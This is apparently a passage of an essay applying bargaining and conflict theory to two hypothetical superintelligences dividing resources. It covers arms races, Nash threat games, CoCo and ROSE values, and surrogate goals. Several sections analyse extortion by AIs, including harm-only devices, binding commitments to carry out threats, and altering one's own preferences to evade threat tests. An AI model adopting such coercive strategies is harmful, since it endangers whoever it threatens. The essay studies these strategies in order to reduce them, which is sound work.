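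In practice, they would probably spend more than that, because weapons bought today affect a war that would settle every later period. In a version of the model in Skaperdas's 2006 article where war permanently damages the contested resource, the division rule implies that each side spends (1 − δ)T/(4(1 − β)) in every period of armed peace. If war would destroy half the resource and β is 0.5, each side spends a quarter of the resource every period. If β is 0.75, each would have to spend half, so both would rather fight because nothing would be left to share.

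The historical evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at best. McBride and Skaperdas mention that civil wars since 1945 have lasted more than seven years on average, long enough for both sides to learn how strong the other is. In the First World War, fighting continued after trench warfare had made a quick victory obviously impossible. Ignorance of the enemy's strength explains neither case well. The hope of lasting dominance fits both, but so do other explanations, such as leaders' fear of losing their positions if they admitted failure. In the 2006 article, Skaperdas knew of no systematic study comparing the rival explanations for particular wars.

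These results apply to a peace treaty more than to a merger. If Alexander's two AIs divided the universe by treaty and both kept their forces, they would have to maintain them indefinitely. Superintelligences that plan over billions of years would have a β very close to 1. A completed merger saves the same future arms spending as a war does, without the destruction, so a long future gives them a strong reason to merge if they can. If they can't make a merger binding, a long future gives them a reason to fight early.

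### Merging without running the arms race

The models assume that the parties buy weapons before they negotiate. Two superintelligences could skip that step if shares were weighted by potential power, since they could forecast the arms race and merge on the terms it would have led to. If a war would destroy half the pool, the two AIs with 100 units each would keep all 200 units instead of the 133.3 left after arming.

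Two AIs can also handle disagreements about their strength. If one claims a secret advantage, the other can promise it a larger share if an inspection confirms the claim, and they can write that promise into the successor they build together. If they disagree about the odds of a war, they could simulate one, or fight over a hundredth of their territory and apply the result to the rest.

This is a good reply to the claim that rational agents must waste half of what they own, but they avoid the waste only if they negotiate before they arm. Skaperdas put arming first because real adversaries usually do. Two AIs that developed in different galaxies can't agree on arms limits before they know about each other, and by then each may have built weapons in case it met someone.

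Suppose the first AI arrives with 33.3 units of arms and the second with none, and a war would destroy half of the remaining 166.7 units. Under the ratio formula, the first AI is certain to win, so it expects 83.3 units from war and gets 125 under Nash's rule. That is more than the 100 it would have had if neither had armed. The second AI could predict this, so it would arm before the meeting too. The only way to remove this incentive is to ignore weapons that already exist, which the armed party has no reason to accept.

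The parties also need a way to enforce a limit on arms while they merge. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) studies whether two sides can stay unarmed when no one can force them to. In its model, each side keeps what it produces during peace, so weapons are useless as long as the peace lasts. But if neither side arms because it expects peace, either could arm secretly and attack. Unarmed peace is therefore impossible in the model if war destroys nothing. If war is destructive, unarmed peace may still fail, and it can last only if the two sides' resources are fairly equal.

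In the pooled model, if everything is open to seizure and the rival has no weapons, an attacker needs almost none to win the 200(1 − δ) units that survive the war. An AI with 100 units is therefore tempted to attack unless the war would destroy at least half of the total. If the two AIs start with 120 and 80 units, the poorer one is tempted unless the war would destroy at least 60%. The richer AI can reduce the temptation by giving away some of its resources beforehand, but Garfinkel and Syropoulos found that this helps only if unarmed peace would be possible for some division of the resources.

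Real countries rarely disarm completely. McBride and Skaperdas note that very few spend less than 1% of their GDP on the military. Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite a count that found 26 of 196 countries have no army, and 7 of those 26 have a treaty with another country that protects them.

AIs may find this easier than countries do. Once a merger is complete, there is no separate party left to arm, so the limit on weapons has to hold only until both sides have handed everything over. The two AIs could inspect the successor as they build it, as Dai proposed, and transfer their resources in small steps so that neither gains much by backing out partway. But inspecting the successor doesn't reveal what either side has hidden elsewhere, and a territory the size of a galaxy has many places to hide weapons.

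The AIs could also find it difficult to agree on the forecast. In the example with 140 and 60 units, where war destroys nothing, the richer AI's predicted share is 50% if m is 1 and 71% if m is 4. The richer AI would therefore argue that a war would be decisive, and the poorer one that it wouldn't. If no such war has happened, they may have little evidence to settle the question. A small test war might not settle it either, since fighting over one star system could be much less decisive than fighting over a galaxy.

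Even when the forecast is perfect, each AI has a reason to invest in whatever the forecast depends on. Suppose each AI has 100 units, a war would destroy half the pool, and m is 1. The first AI then develops weapon designs that make each unit of its arms 2.25 times as effective as its rival's. In an arms race, it would end up with about 57% of the pool. If the two skip the race and merge on those terms, the first AI gets about 113 units instead of 100 without building any weapons. It would be willing to use up to about 23 units to develop the designs, because this shrinks the shared pool and its rival bears part of the loss. If the rival develops equally good designs, the shares return to half each, and both have wasted the resources they spent on them.

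Before either AI does the research, the two could extend the forecast to cover this contest too, and agree on the shares it would have led to. This can work only once they can make binding agreements with each other, so anything a party did earlier to improve its prospects still raises its share.

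## Threats to destroy what a rival values

A party that can make a breakdown in talks worse for its rival can get a better deal, even if its chance of winning a war doesn't improve. This power to hurt is different from the power to win, which is the ability to end up with the disputed resources. A party with the power to hurt can leave its rival worse off whoever gets those resources. Many weapons provide both kinds of power, but the two affect a bargain differently.

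Suppose a war over 100 units of resources would destroy 20 of them, and the second AI is certain to win. The war payoffs are 0 and 80, so Nash's rule gives the first AI 10 units and the second 90. Now suppose the first AI, while losing, could do damage that its rival would give up 100 units to avoid. The war payoffs become 0 and −20, the surplus from avoiding war grows from 20 to 120, and Nash's rule gives the first AI 60 units and the second 40. The first AI gets most of the resources even though it would lose any war. Under Nash's rule, the scorched-earth response in Alexander's essay is therefore a reason to give the losing side a larger share, as well as a reason not to fight.

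A party's power to win is limited because its chance of victory can't exceed 100%. In this war, certain victory is worth 90 units, and no weapon can add to that. The party's power to hurt its rival is limited only if there is a limit to how badly things can go for the rival.

### Nash's game with threats

Nash's 1950 theory took the disagreement point as fixed. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to situations where the players choose what happens if they fail to agree. The game has four steps:

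1. Each player chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no agreement.
2. The players tell each other their threats.
3. Each player states a demand, without consulting the other.
4. If both demands are feasible together, each player gets what it demanded. If not, both must carry out their threats.

Many pairs of demands are stable at the third step. If one player demands 70 units out of 100, the other does best to demand 30, and the same is true of 60 and 40. Nash singled out one pair by supposing that the players are slightly unsure which demands are feasible together. As this uncertainty shrinks, their demands approach the 1950 solution, with the payoffs from the two threats as the disagreement point. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) develops another way to choose among the stable outcomes, which Nash suggested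 but did not pursue.

Both players can work this out in advance, so at the first step each chooses the threat that will get it the best deal. The threat point is the pair of payoffs they would receive if both threats were carried out. Neither player expects to carry out its threat, because both know they will agree.

A player may therefore threaten an action that it would never take for its own sake. In a game from Treutlein, two players get 3 each if they act independently and could get 4 each by cooperating. If acting independently is the fallback, Nash's rule selects 4 for each. But one player also has an option that would lower its own payoff from 3 to 2 and the other's from 3 to −3. If it threatens to use that option, and the resulting payoffs become the fallback, the rule selects 4.75 for the player making the threat and 2.5 for the other. The threatened player then gets less than the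 3 it would have had with no threats and no agreement.

### The CoCo value

With V as the total to divide, Nash's rule under transferable utility can be rewritten as

x₁ = (V + d₁ − d₂)/2.

So a party receives half of the total plus half of the difference between its own disagreement payoff and its rival's. The threats don't affect the total, so the first party wants a fallback that makes d₁ − d₂ as large as possible, while its rival wants to make the same number as small as possible. This makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such games have a definite value if the players can randomize. A harmful option is useful as a threat whenever it would hurt the rival more than it hurts the party using it.

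*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the result with two hot-dog vendors. There are 80 customers at an airport and 200 at a beach. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and if they choose the same place they split its customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined profit is highest, at $680, if the $3 vendor has the beach and the $1 vendor goes to the airport. The $3 vendor should end up with half of 680 + 300 − 100, which is $440, and the $1 vendor with the remaining $240. Since the airport brings in only $80, the $3 vendor pays the $1 vendor $160.

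The Kalais call this division the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, because it separates a game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. For the vendors, the cooperative part is worth $340 each, the highest average they can reach. The competitive part is worth $100 to one and −$100 to the other. Adding the parts gives $440 and $240.

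Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that the main rules theorists had proposed for bargaining with threats all agree with the CoCo value when the players can make side payments. They also derive the value from a short list of axioms. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give axioms for games with any number of players. One of these axioms is that everyone gets the same amount if no group has an effective threat.

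One of the Kalais' axioms is that an extra option never makes its owner worse off. The LessWrong writer Diffractor (2022) rejects it in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of its driver, any sensible opponent will swerve. If the car gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that its driver swerve some of the time. Diffractor thinks the axiom hides the difference between harm that someone can't help causing and harm that they choose. A person might pay a lot to someone who was locked into hurting them by bad luck, but that doesn't mean they should pay someone who could decide not to hurt them.

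### A device that only hurts

Suppose two AIs can divide 100 units if they agree and would have 30 each if they don't. The CoCo value gives each 50. Either AI could spend 5 units to build a device that produces nothing and wins no territory, but would reduce its rival's payoff by 40 units if talks failed. If one AI builds it, the rival's disagreement payoff drops from 30 to −10. The builder's share becomes half of 100 + 30 + 10, which is 70, and the rival's becomes 30. After subtracting the 5 units spent on the device, the builder has 65.

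If both AIs build one, each has a disagreement payoff of −10, and the shares return to 50 each, minus the 5 units each AI spent. The table lists the first AI's payoff first.

| | Second AI does not build | Second AI builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI does not build** | 50, 50 | 30, 65 |
| **First AI builds** | 65, 30 | 45, 45 |

Each AI gains 15 units by building, whatever its rival does. So both build and end up with 45, when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

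A party's share rises by half of any harm it could do to its rival, and the rival's share falls by the same amount. Diffractor gives the same arithmetic in dollars, where an option that a rival would pay $1,000 to avoid lets its owner demand $500. A party therefore gains by building any device that takes resources worth less than half the harm it could do, or less than 20 units in this example.

In the arms models, each extra weapon usually adds less to a side's chance of winning as that chance nears 100%. Under the CoCo formula, each extra unit of potential harm moves a party's share by the same amount, so if the first 40 units move it by 20, the next 40 do too. Diffractor objects that using the CoCo value as a general rule would reward everyone for inventing worse and worse ways to hurt their opponents, even if nobody ever used them.

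### Why harm could be cheap

Human enemies usually want some of the same things, which weakens threats to destroy those things. A country that ruins a province, for example, can't use it afterwards. If the owner of the device would also lose 30 units by using it, the owner's disagreement payoff would fall to 0 and its share would be 55. Subtracting the 5 units used to build the device leaves the owner with 50, which is no better than without it.

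AIs with unrelated goals may lose much less by carrying out such threats. A paperclip AI has no reason to care what happens to anything else its rival values, so it loses only the resources it uses to harm those things. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

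A party's exposure to threats depends on what it cares about. Suppose an AI cares only about the number of thumbtacks, and having none is worth 0 to it, so nobody can push its disagreement payoff below 0. If that payoff starts at 30, the most harm anyone can threaten is 30 units, which would change equal shares to 65 for the threatener and 35 for the AI. An agent that cares about suffering has no such floor, because there could always be more suffering. If the threat point sets the terms of a merger, agents that want to prevent something bad will tend to lose the most, and agents indifferent to it will tend to gain the most.

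A threat also has to be believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make unbreakable contracts possible, and they count this as a reason for optimism about trade between people with different values. But a party that can bind itself to a contract may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat.

### What happens if threats are carried out

In Nash's game, both players know the payoffs and the threats, so they always settle. In practice, a party that makes a threat has to guess how much the other will give up. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, compares leaders to poker players who see only their own cards. A leader who knew how determined the other side was could demand exactly as much as it would concede, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its determination, since that could get it a better offer.

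Threats can also work by creating a risk that neither side fully controls. In *Political Brinkmanship and Compromise* (Herrera, Macé and Núñez, 2023), two parties vote on a series of randomly chosen deals, each at least as good for both as the status quo. Each time either party rejects a deal, there is a small chance of a crisis that leaves both worse off than the status quo. This risk makes the parties more willing to compromise overall. But if they would be likely to reject most deals in the absence of the risk, adding it lowers their combined welfare, because the danger of a crisis outweighs the benefit of settling sooner.

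The party that would suffer less in a crisis can still gain from a threat that risks disaster for both. Suppose each party values the status quo at 0 and the possible deals at between 0 and 2, and in a crisis one party would lose 0.2 and the other 0.8. Both are patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. By the formulas of Herrera and colleagues, each can expect about 0.91 if there is no risk of a crisis. If each rejected offer carries a 1% risk of a crisis, the less vulnerable party can expect 1.02 and the other 0.72. The talks then have about a 5% chance of ending in a crisis.

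Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that executed threats could remove most of the value of the future, even if they used only a small fraction of all resources. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things of similar size. Some bad things may also take far fewer resources to produce than to compensate for. Suppose 1% of resources went into executed threats, and each unit of them did 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The other 99% would not make up for that harm, even if all of it were used well.

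Another kind of moral view puts an upper limit on how much good there can be and counts good and bad separately. Once the future has reached that limit, more good things can't offset any harm. If there is a lower limit at least as far from zero, a very large civilization would probably reach both, and the total would be zero or less. If there is no lower limit, the total would probably be negative. In Forethought's comparison, a very good future remains likely despite executed threats on only one kind of view, where value has an upper limit, good and bad offset each other directly, and bad things don't count for much more than good ones.

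Extortion could do damage even if nobody carried out a threat. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. They conclude that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort.

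The argument depends on the assumption that executed threats would use up a small but meaningful fraction of resources, and nobody has a good estimate of that fraction. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that they have not studied the subject in depth. There is little public writing about it, partly because people worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more common.

### Whether anyone would carry out a failed threat

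Once talks have failed, a punishment can no longer improve the deal. A party that cares only about its own payoff will not carry out a punishment that lowers that payoff, and a rival that knows this can ignore the threat. This problem doesn't arise in Nash's game because the players must do what they threatened. Treutlein points out that people often can't credibly commit to carrying out such threats, so the threat point may be a poor model of how humans bargain.

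People do sometimes punish others when it gains them nothing. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) had pairs of people negotiate online over 100 tokens, with fixed payoffs for each if they didn't agree. In some groups, one member of each pair could respond to a failed negotiation by cutting the other's payoff to zero, but this also reduced their own to 9 tokens, when they would otherwise have had at least 30. The other person didn't learn of this choice until the experiment ended, so a purely selfish person would never do it, but some people did. Overall, the threat was believable enough that the people facing it earned considerably less, but not enough to significantly raise the earnings of those who could carry it out.

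Repeated dealings also weaken the objection. If one party hurts the other while they keep negotiating, the harm can put pressure on the next round of talks, so it isn't pointless. Abreu and Pearce found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original game. Brinkmanship also avoids part of the problem, because the party that creates the risk doesn't have to choose disaster once talks have failed.

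This objection protects a superintelligence only if its rivals cannot bind themselves to carry out their threats, or at least cannot prove that they have. Dai's version of a merger assumes that two AIs can check how a third one will behave. If they can, a party might be able to prove that it has made itself unable to cancel a punishment. The objection is also weakest when a party would lose almost nothing by carrying out its threat, since it then needs only a weak reason to do so.

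### Refusing to give in

An agent might deter threats by refusing to concede anything to them. Treutlein thinks it is reasonable to expect rational agents to do this, and says a party should not use an opponent's threat as the disagreement point when judging what it would gain from a deal.

In the device example, the builder ends up with 65 units if the rival gives in, 15 more than without the device. If the rival refuses, talks collapse, and the builder carries out its threat, the builder ends up with only 25 units, 25 fewer than without the device. Building it is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival gives in is above 62.5%. The rival's policy can deter the builder without making refusal certain, as long as the builder thinks refusal is likely enough.

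But the builder might plan to back down and accept an equal split if the rival refuses. It would then lose only the 5 units it spent on the device, so it would build if it saw more than a 25% chance that the rival would give in. Being able to back down makes the threat safer to try, though also less frightening to the rival.

A policy of refusal works only if the other party knows about it before paying for the device or committing to use it. The refusing party must also stick to the policy when the threat is real. In the example, it would get 30 units by giving in and −10 by refusing, so an agent that reconsiders at that point will give in. Some decision theories avoid this. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have been best before it learned what situation it was in, and that may be a policy of refusal if refusing prevents most threats.

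The same reasoning can favor the party making the threat. A commenter on Diffractor's post argued that an updateless agent could just as well choose a policy of carrying out harsh threats, because the policy benefits the agent if others respond to it. If an agent that always refuses meets one that always carries out its threats, they end up in the breakdown both hoped to avoid. Each would have done better by learning the other's policy before choosing its own, but the theory doesn't determine which of them should adapt.

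An agent that refuses threats also needs to recognize them, which depends on what it thinks would have happened otherwise. Diffractor suggests asking whether a party would still choose its fallback if it expected the talks to fail. The hot-dog vendors would both go to the beach anyway, so their fallback isn't a threat. An AI that expected no deal would have no reason to use a device that only harms its rival. The commenter noticed that an agent could get around this test by changing its own preferences before the talks, so that it sincerely wanted a fallback that hurts its rival.

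### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed a different defense in 2018. An agent that fears threats adds a surrogate goal to its real ones. The new goal concerns something the agent never cared about before and doesn't harm anything it values. For example, the agent might come to dislike gold cubes of one exact size, and be willing to give up as much to prevent them as to prevent the suffering it really cares about. An extorter can then threaten to make the cubes. If the talks fail and the extorter carries out the threat, it makes harmless gold cubes instead of causing suffering.

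The scheme works only if others have no reason to prefer the original target. They must believe the agent will concede as much over gold cubes as over suffering, and the cubes must be at least as easy to threaten. But if the cubes are much easier to threaten, more parties will make threats and the agent will lose more resources. The agent must also prevent the new goal from distorting the rest of its behavior, and any successor it builds must keep the goal.

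A surrogate goal limits the damage from executed threats, but it doesn't remove the gain from making them. If the agent would give up 40 units to prevent the cubes, the CoCo formula still gives its rival 70 units out of 100, so the rival has as much reason to build a device as before.

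## Division rules that give threats less weight

Parties that want to keep bargaining but reward threats less could switch to a division rule that depends less on the disagreement point.

When the amount to divide is fixed, any change of division rule that gives one party more leaves the other with less. But if the parties arm before they bargain, a rule that rewards arms less can leave both with more.

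### How three rules reward arming

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three division rules in a two-stage model. Two parties dispute a stretch of land. In the first stage, each divides its labor between making guns and productive work, and no contract can limit the guns. In the second, they divide the land by a rule both knew from the start, then use land and labor to produce goods. If they fought instead, the winner would take all the disputed land, and their guns would determine each side's odds of winning. Fighting destroys nothing in this model, but each extra unit of land adds less output than the last, so both parties prefer a certain share to a gamble on all the disputed land.

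The rules use two reference points for each party. Its threat payoff is what it expects from fighting, and its ideal payoff is the most it could get from a deal its rival would still accept.

- The split-the-surplus rule gives both parties the same gain over their threat payoffs.
- The equal-sacrifice rule makes both give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves both the same fraction of the way from their threat payoff to their ideal payoff.

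Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of land, each has 100 units of labor left for production, and output is the square root of land times labor. The first AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, perhaps because its territory is easier to defend. The winner would hold all the land and produce 100 units, so the threat payoffs are 60 and 40. The second AI can produce 40 units with 16 units of land, so the first AI's ideal is to keep the other 84 and produce 91.7. The second AI's ideal payoff is 80, since the first AI would accept 36 units of land.

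Splitting the surplus gives the AIs outputs of 80 and 60, each 20 above its threat payoff, and the first AI gets 64 units of land. Equal sacrifice gives them outputs of 76.3 and 64.6, each about 15.4 below its ideal, and the first AI gets 58.2 units of land. At even odds, both rules give each AI 50 units of land. Raising its odds from 50% to 60% therefore gains the first AI 14 units of land under surplus splitting and about 8 under equal sacrifice.

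The difference comes from diminishing returns. When the odds rise from 50% to 60%, the first AI's threat payoff rises by 10, but its ideal payoff rises by only about 5. Its rival would now settle for 16 units of land instead of 25, and the 9 extra units add less to the output of an AI that already had 75. Equal sacrifice depends on the threat payoffs only through their weaker effect on the ideal payoffs.

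The two rules also distribute the output lost to arming differently. Under split-the-surplus, the loss shrinks a surplus that both parties share, while the armed party keeps the whole benefit of the gun. Under equal sacrifice, the loss lowers the armed party's own ideal payoff, which counts against that party in the division.

Now suppose each AI starts with 100 units of labor and chooses how many guns to build, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the guns. The AIs end up equally armed, and each takes half the land.

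| Rule | Land for an AI with 60% odds | Labor each AI spends on guns | Output of each AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 64.0 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 60.7 | 35.0 | 57.0 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58.2 | 26.8 | 60.5 |

Without guns, each would produce 70.7. Anbarci and colleagues proved that two identical parties always follow this order under fairly general assumptions about production and fighting, with arming highest under split-the-surplus and lowest under equal sacrifice, and welfare in the reverse order. They left Nash's rule out of the proof because it was hard to compare algebraically, but in their simulations it behaved much like Kalai-Smorodinsky. In the example, Nash's rule would give the AI with 60% odds 60.9 units of land.

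The result can fail when the parties differ greatly. Changing the rule then shifts the shares directly, and one party may lose more from that shift than it saves on guns. In numerical tests with unequal resources and technologies, the parties sometimes had no preferred rule in common. This happened only when the differences were large, and neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was ever the best rule for both parties.

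The rules differ only if the Pareto frontier is curved, which is a more serious limit for value handshakes. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, point out that with a straight frontier all the standard symmetric rules give the same division. The two AIs with war payoffs of 48 and 32, for example, value every unit equally. Their ideal payoffs are 68 and 52, and an equal sacrifice of 10 leaves them with 58 and 42, the same as under Nash's rule. Two AIs that just want as much material as possible for paperclips and thumbtacks would therefore gain nothing by switching among these rules.

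### When the rivals can also trade

If a war would end valuable trade, some division rules can remove the incentive to arm. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) studies two countries that arm, divide what remains of their pooled resources, and then trade. Each country makes a different good, and consumers want both. The winner of a war would take the whole pool but have nobody to trade with.

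The table applies their model to two countries that start with 100 units each. In the middle column, half the pool plus trade is worth 71% as much as the whole pool without trade. In the right-hand column, the two are worth the same.

| Arms each country buys | Smaller gains from trade | Larger gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| If they expect war | 50 | 50 |
| Split-the-surplus | 41.4 | 33.3 or 0 |
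| Nash | 36.7 | 20 |
| Equal sacrifice | 31.5 | 0 |

Equal sacrifice reduces arming to zero because a country that could dictate the division would leave its rival a good share, so that the rival had something to sell. The country's ideal payoff then no longer depends on how little the rival would accept, so weapons can't change it. Under split-the-surplus, either both countries stay unarmed or both stay armed. If neither has weapons, the first to buy one could claim nearly the whole pool, but this would be worth no more to it than half the pool and a trading partner. If both already have weapons, each wants to keep them. Nash's rule always leads to some arming in this model.

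Two superintelligences may be closer to the middle column, or beyond it, where trade is worth even less. An AI that wants only paperclips has no use for thumbtacks, and it may be able to make anything else its rival can make. It could still gain by trading resources that suit thumbtacks for resources that suit paperclips, but nobody knows how much it would gain.

### Fallbacks that are not threats

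The rules compared so far treat a weapon that wins territory the same as one that only causes harm, since both change the threat payoffs. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* tries to remove the reward for pure harm. It applies the earlier test of whether a party would still choose its fallback if talks had failed. The parties would pick an equilibrium as their fallback, meaning a pair of actions where neither party would want to change its own, and divide the surplus over it equally.

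The same post favors correlated equilibria, in which both parties act on a shared random signal. In the game of Chicken, a coin toss could determine which driver swerves and which goes straight, and neither would gain by ignoring the result if the other followed it. Computers can also find correlated equilibria much more easily than Nash equilibria.

The main problem is that many games have several equilibria. Chicken has one in which the first driver swerves and one in which the second does, so the drivers would have to bargain over the fallback before bargaining over anything else. The method also fails to exclude harm that an AI loses nothing by causing. If using a destructive device is as good for the AI as not using it, the harmful outcome is an equilibrium too. With three or more parties, the method also needs to specify what each group could get on its own, which depends on whether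 everyone else would act together.

One commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when talks fail, but parties that always reach a deal would never find out what that is.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed a different rule, the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. In a simple example, Bob chooses between two actions, and Alice can only pay him. One action gives Alice 0 and Bob 41, and the other gives Alice 60 and Bob 20. The second has the higher total, 80, but Bob would not choose it without a payment.

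Under ROSE, Alice pays Bob just enough to match the best he could do for himself. Bob takes the second action and Alice pays him 21, leaving her with 39 and him with 41. The CoCo value instead divides the total of 80 equally, then adjusts for how far ahead of Alice Bob's fallback would put him. His fallback is the first action, which would put him 41 ahead, so Alice gets (80 − 41)/2 = 19.5 and Bob gets 60.5.

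If Bob also has a third action that gives Alice −100 and him 35, the CoCo value changes to −27.5 for Alice and 107.5 for Bob, so Alice would do better if Bob had never existed. Bob would never choose this action for its own sake, but it changes the CoCo value because it would put him 135 ahead of Alice. ROSE doesn't change, because the best Bob can do for himself is still 41 and the highest total is still 80.

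| Bob's options | CoCo value (Alice, Bob) | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 41) and (60, 20) | 19.5, 60.5 | 19.5, 60.5 | 39, 41 |
| The same, plus (−100, 35) | −27.5, 107.5 | 19.5, 60.5 | 39, 41 |
| The same, plus (−100, 41.01) | −30.5, 110.5 | −30.5, 110.5 | 38.99, 41.01 |

The equilibrium fallback also ignores the threat in the middle row. But if Bob likes the harmful action slightly more than his other options, as in the bottom row, that action becomes his fallback, and Alice loses 50 units because of a 0.01 difference in Bob's payoff. A rival could exploit this by developing a slight preference for harming others. In the same case, ROSE gives Bob only the extra 0.01.

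In this one-sided case, five conditions lead to ROSE and nothing else:

1. Each party gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone.
2. An option that only duplicates what a party can already do changes nothing.
3. The parties never settle for a deal that both could improve on.
4. Bob never loses by gaining options.
5. If Bob gets buttons that destroy any amount of either party's payoff at no cost to press, the deal stays the same.

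The proof builds Bob's real options in steps. It starts with a game in which Bob can take the action worth (60, 20) or press a button that gives Alice 39 and himself 41. Bob can guarantee himself 41 and Alice can't get less than 39. These amounts add up to the 80 available, so the deal must be 39 and 41. The next step adds the destruction buttons. By the fifth condition, this doesn't change the deal. Adding Bob's remaining actions, (0, 41) and the threat worth (−100, 35), doesn't change it either, because he could already produce both outcomes by pressing the first button and destroying some of the payoffs. The last step removes all the buttons. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than 41, but he can still guarantee himself 41, which leaves Alice with 39.

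If both parties can act, ROSE imagines a coin toss for who goes first. The party that goes first commits to an action and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that is best overall. Write S₁ and S₂ for the most each could keep by going first. The party that goes second then proposes the best plan available to the two of them, guarantees the other the amount it could have kept, and takes the rest. Averaged over the coin toss, the first party gets

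x₁ = (V + S₁ − S₂)/2.

The CoCo value has the same form, but with the disagreement payoffs in place of S₁ and S₂. A device that would do a rival the same harm whatever the rival did doesn't change S₁ or S₂. It reduces the total and the rival's best alternative by the same amount, so its owner can't extract more than before.

In the Kalais' example of two hot-dog vendors, ROSE gives a very different result from the CoCo value, although neither vendor makes a threat. If the $3 vendor goes first and claims the beach, the $1 vendor could follow it there and earn $100. It accepts $20 to go to the airport and earn $80 instead, which leaves the $3 vendor with $580. If the $1 vendor goes first and claims the beach, the $3 vendor could earn $300 there too. The $1 vendor has to pay the $3 vendor $60 to move to the airport, and keeps $140. ROSE therefore gives the $3 vendor $560 and the $1 vendor $120,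 compared with $440 and $240 under the CoCo value. A party that gives up the CoCo value to protect itself from threats may lose a lot in ordinary bargains.

ROSE also only partly keeps the CoCo value's axiom that extra options never hurt their owner. Together with the other axioms, the full version would force the parties back to the CoCo value, so ROSE applies it only to the party that goes first. A party that goes second may lose by having more options. In Chicken, for example, a driver may do worse with a steering wheel than without one. In return, ROSE ensures that a small change in the parties' preferences has only a small effect, identical parties get equal amounts, and nobody gets less than they could guarantee alone.

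A less attractive property of ROSE is that nobody gets more than the best payoff they could get without side payments. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can hand it over or throw it away. Without a side payment, the baker's best payoff is 0, so under ROSE the customer gets the loaf for nothing, or for a cent. The baker could avoid this by agreeing on a price before baking, but an AI that had already spent resources on something useful to its rival would be in the same position as a baker with a finished loaf.

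### Threats that still pay

The fifth condition covers only harm that doesn't depend on what the victim does. A threat such as "I will ruin everything unless you give me what I want" can still benefit the threatener, because it makes every response except surrender worse for the victim.

In the earlier scorched-earth example, an AI that was certain to lose a war over 100 units could threaten damage that its rival would give up 100 units to avoid. The threat raised its share from 10 to 60 under Nash's rule, but raises it only to 50 under ROSE. If the losing AI goes first, it can demand all 100 units, since its rival would rather accept nothing than fight. The rival can also demand everything if it goes first, and the average of the two outcomes is an even split. Threatening ten times as much damage would still get the losing AI only 50, so ROSE rewards the threat but removes the incentive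 to keep increasing it.

ROSE does not reduce the incentive to build weapons that help win a war. For the AIs with war payoffs of 48 and 32, the most each could keep by going first is 68 and 52, and averaging over the coin toss gives 58 and 42. If the first AI then builds weapons that raise its chance of victory to 70%, its share rises to 66, the same increase as under Nash's rule. Parties that use ROSE would still have a reason to arm, though less reason to build devices that only cause harm.

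Another gap appears when the parties can't make side payments. ROSE then compares their gains in an imaginary currency whose exchange rate depends on the deal, and more than one deal may be consistent with its own rate. Every such deal is at least as good for both parties as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, as long as the loser can walk away. But one deal may favor Alice and another Bob. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which to choose, with each round narrowing what remains in dispute, but hasn't proved that this works. Diffractor also reported finding another rule that provably avoids the problem of conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

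### What would lead rivals to adopt such a rule

Identical parties would both choose equal sacrifice over split-the-surplus if they chose before arming. Once they have armed, the total is fixed, and the better-armed party would lose by switching to equal sacrifice. The rule therefore has to be in place, or at least expected, before anyone arms.

A shared norm could bring this about. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that politicians may help support such a norm when they condemn threats in speeches, even while their countries continue to arm. Article 9 of Japan's constitution, for example, renounces the threat of force, yet Japan has armed forces. Such speeches could help keep the norm visible, even if they look hypocritical, and so reduce what everyone expects to gain from weapons.

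Garfinkel and colleagues worked out when such a norm can survive without anyone to enforce it. In their model, a party with probability p of winning a war receives the share

bp + (1 − b)/2.

The number b measures how much weapons count. If b is 0, the parties split everything equally regardless of arms. If it is 1, they divide by the odds of victory. Nash's rule corresponds to setting b equal to the fraction of the prize that would survive a war. As with unarmed peace in the pooled model, a norm with b at 0 can hold only if a war would destroy at least half the prize. If war is less destructive, weapons have to count for something, and b must be at least

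1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ)),

where φ is the fraction that survives.

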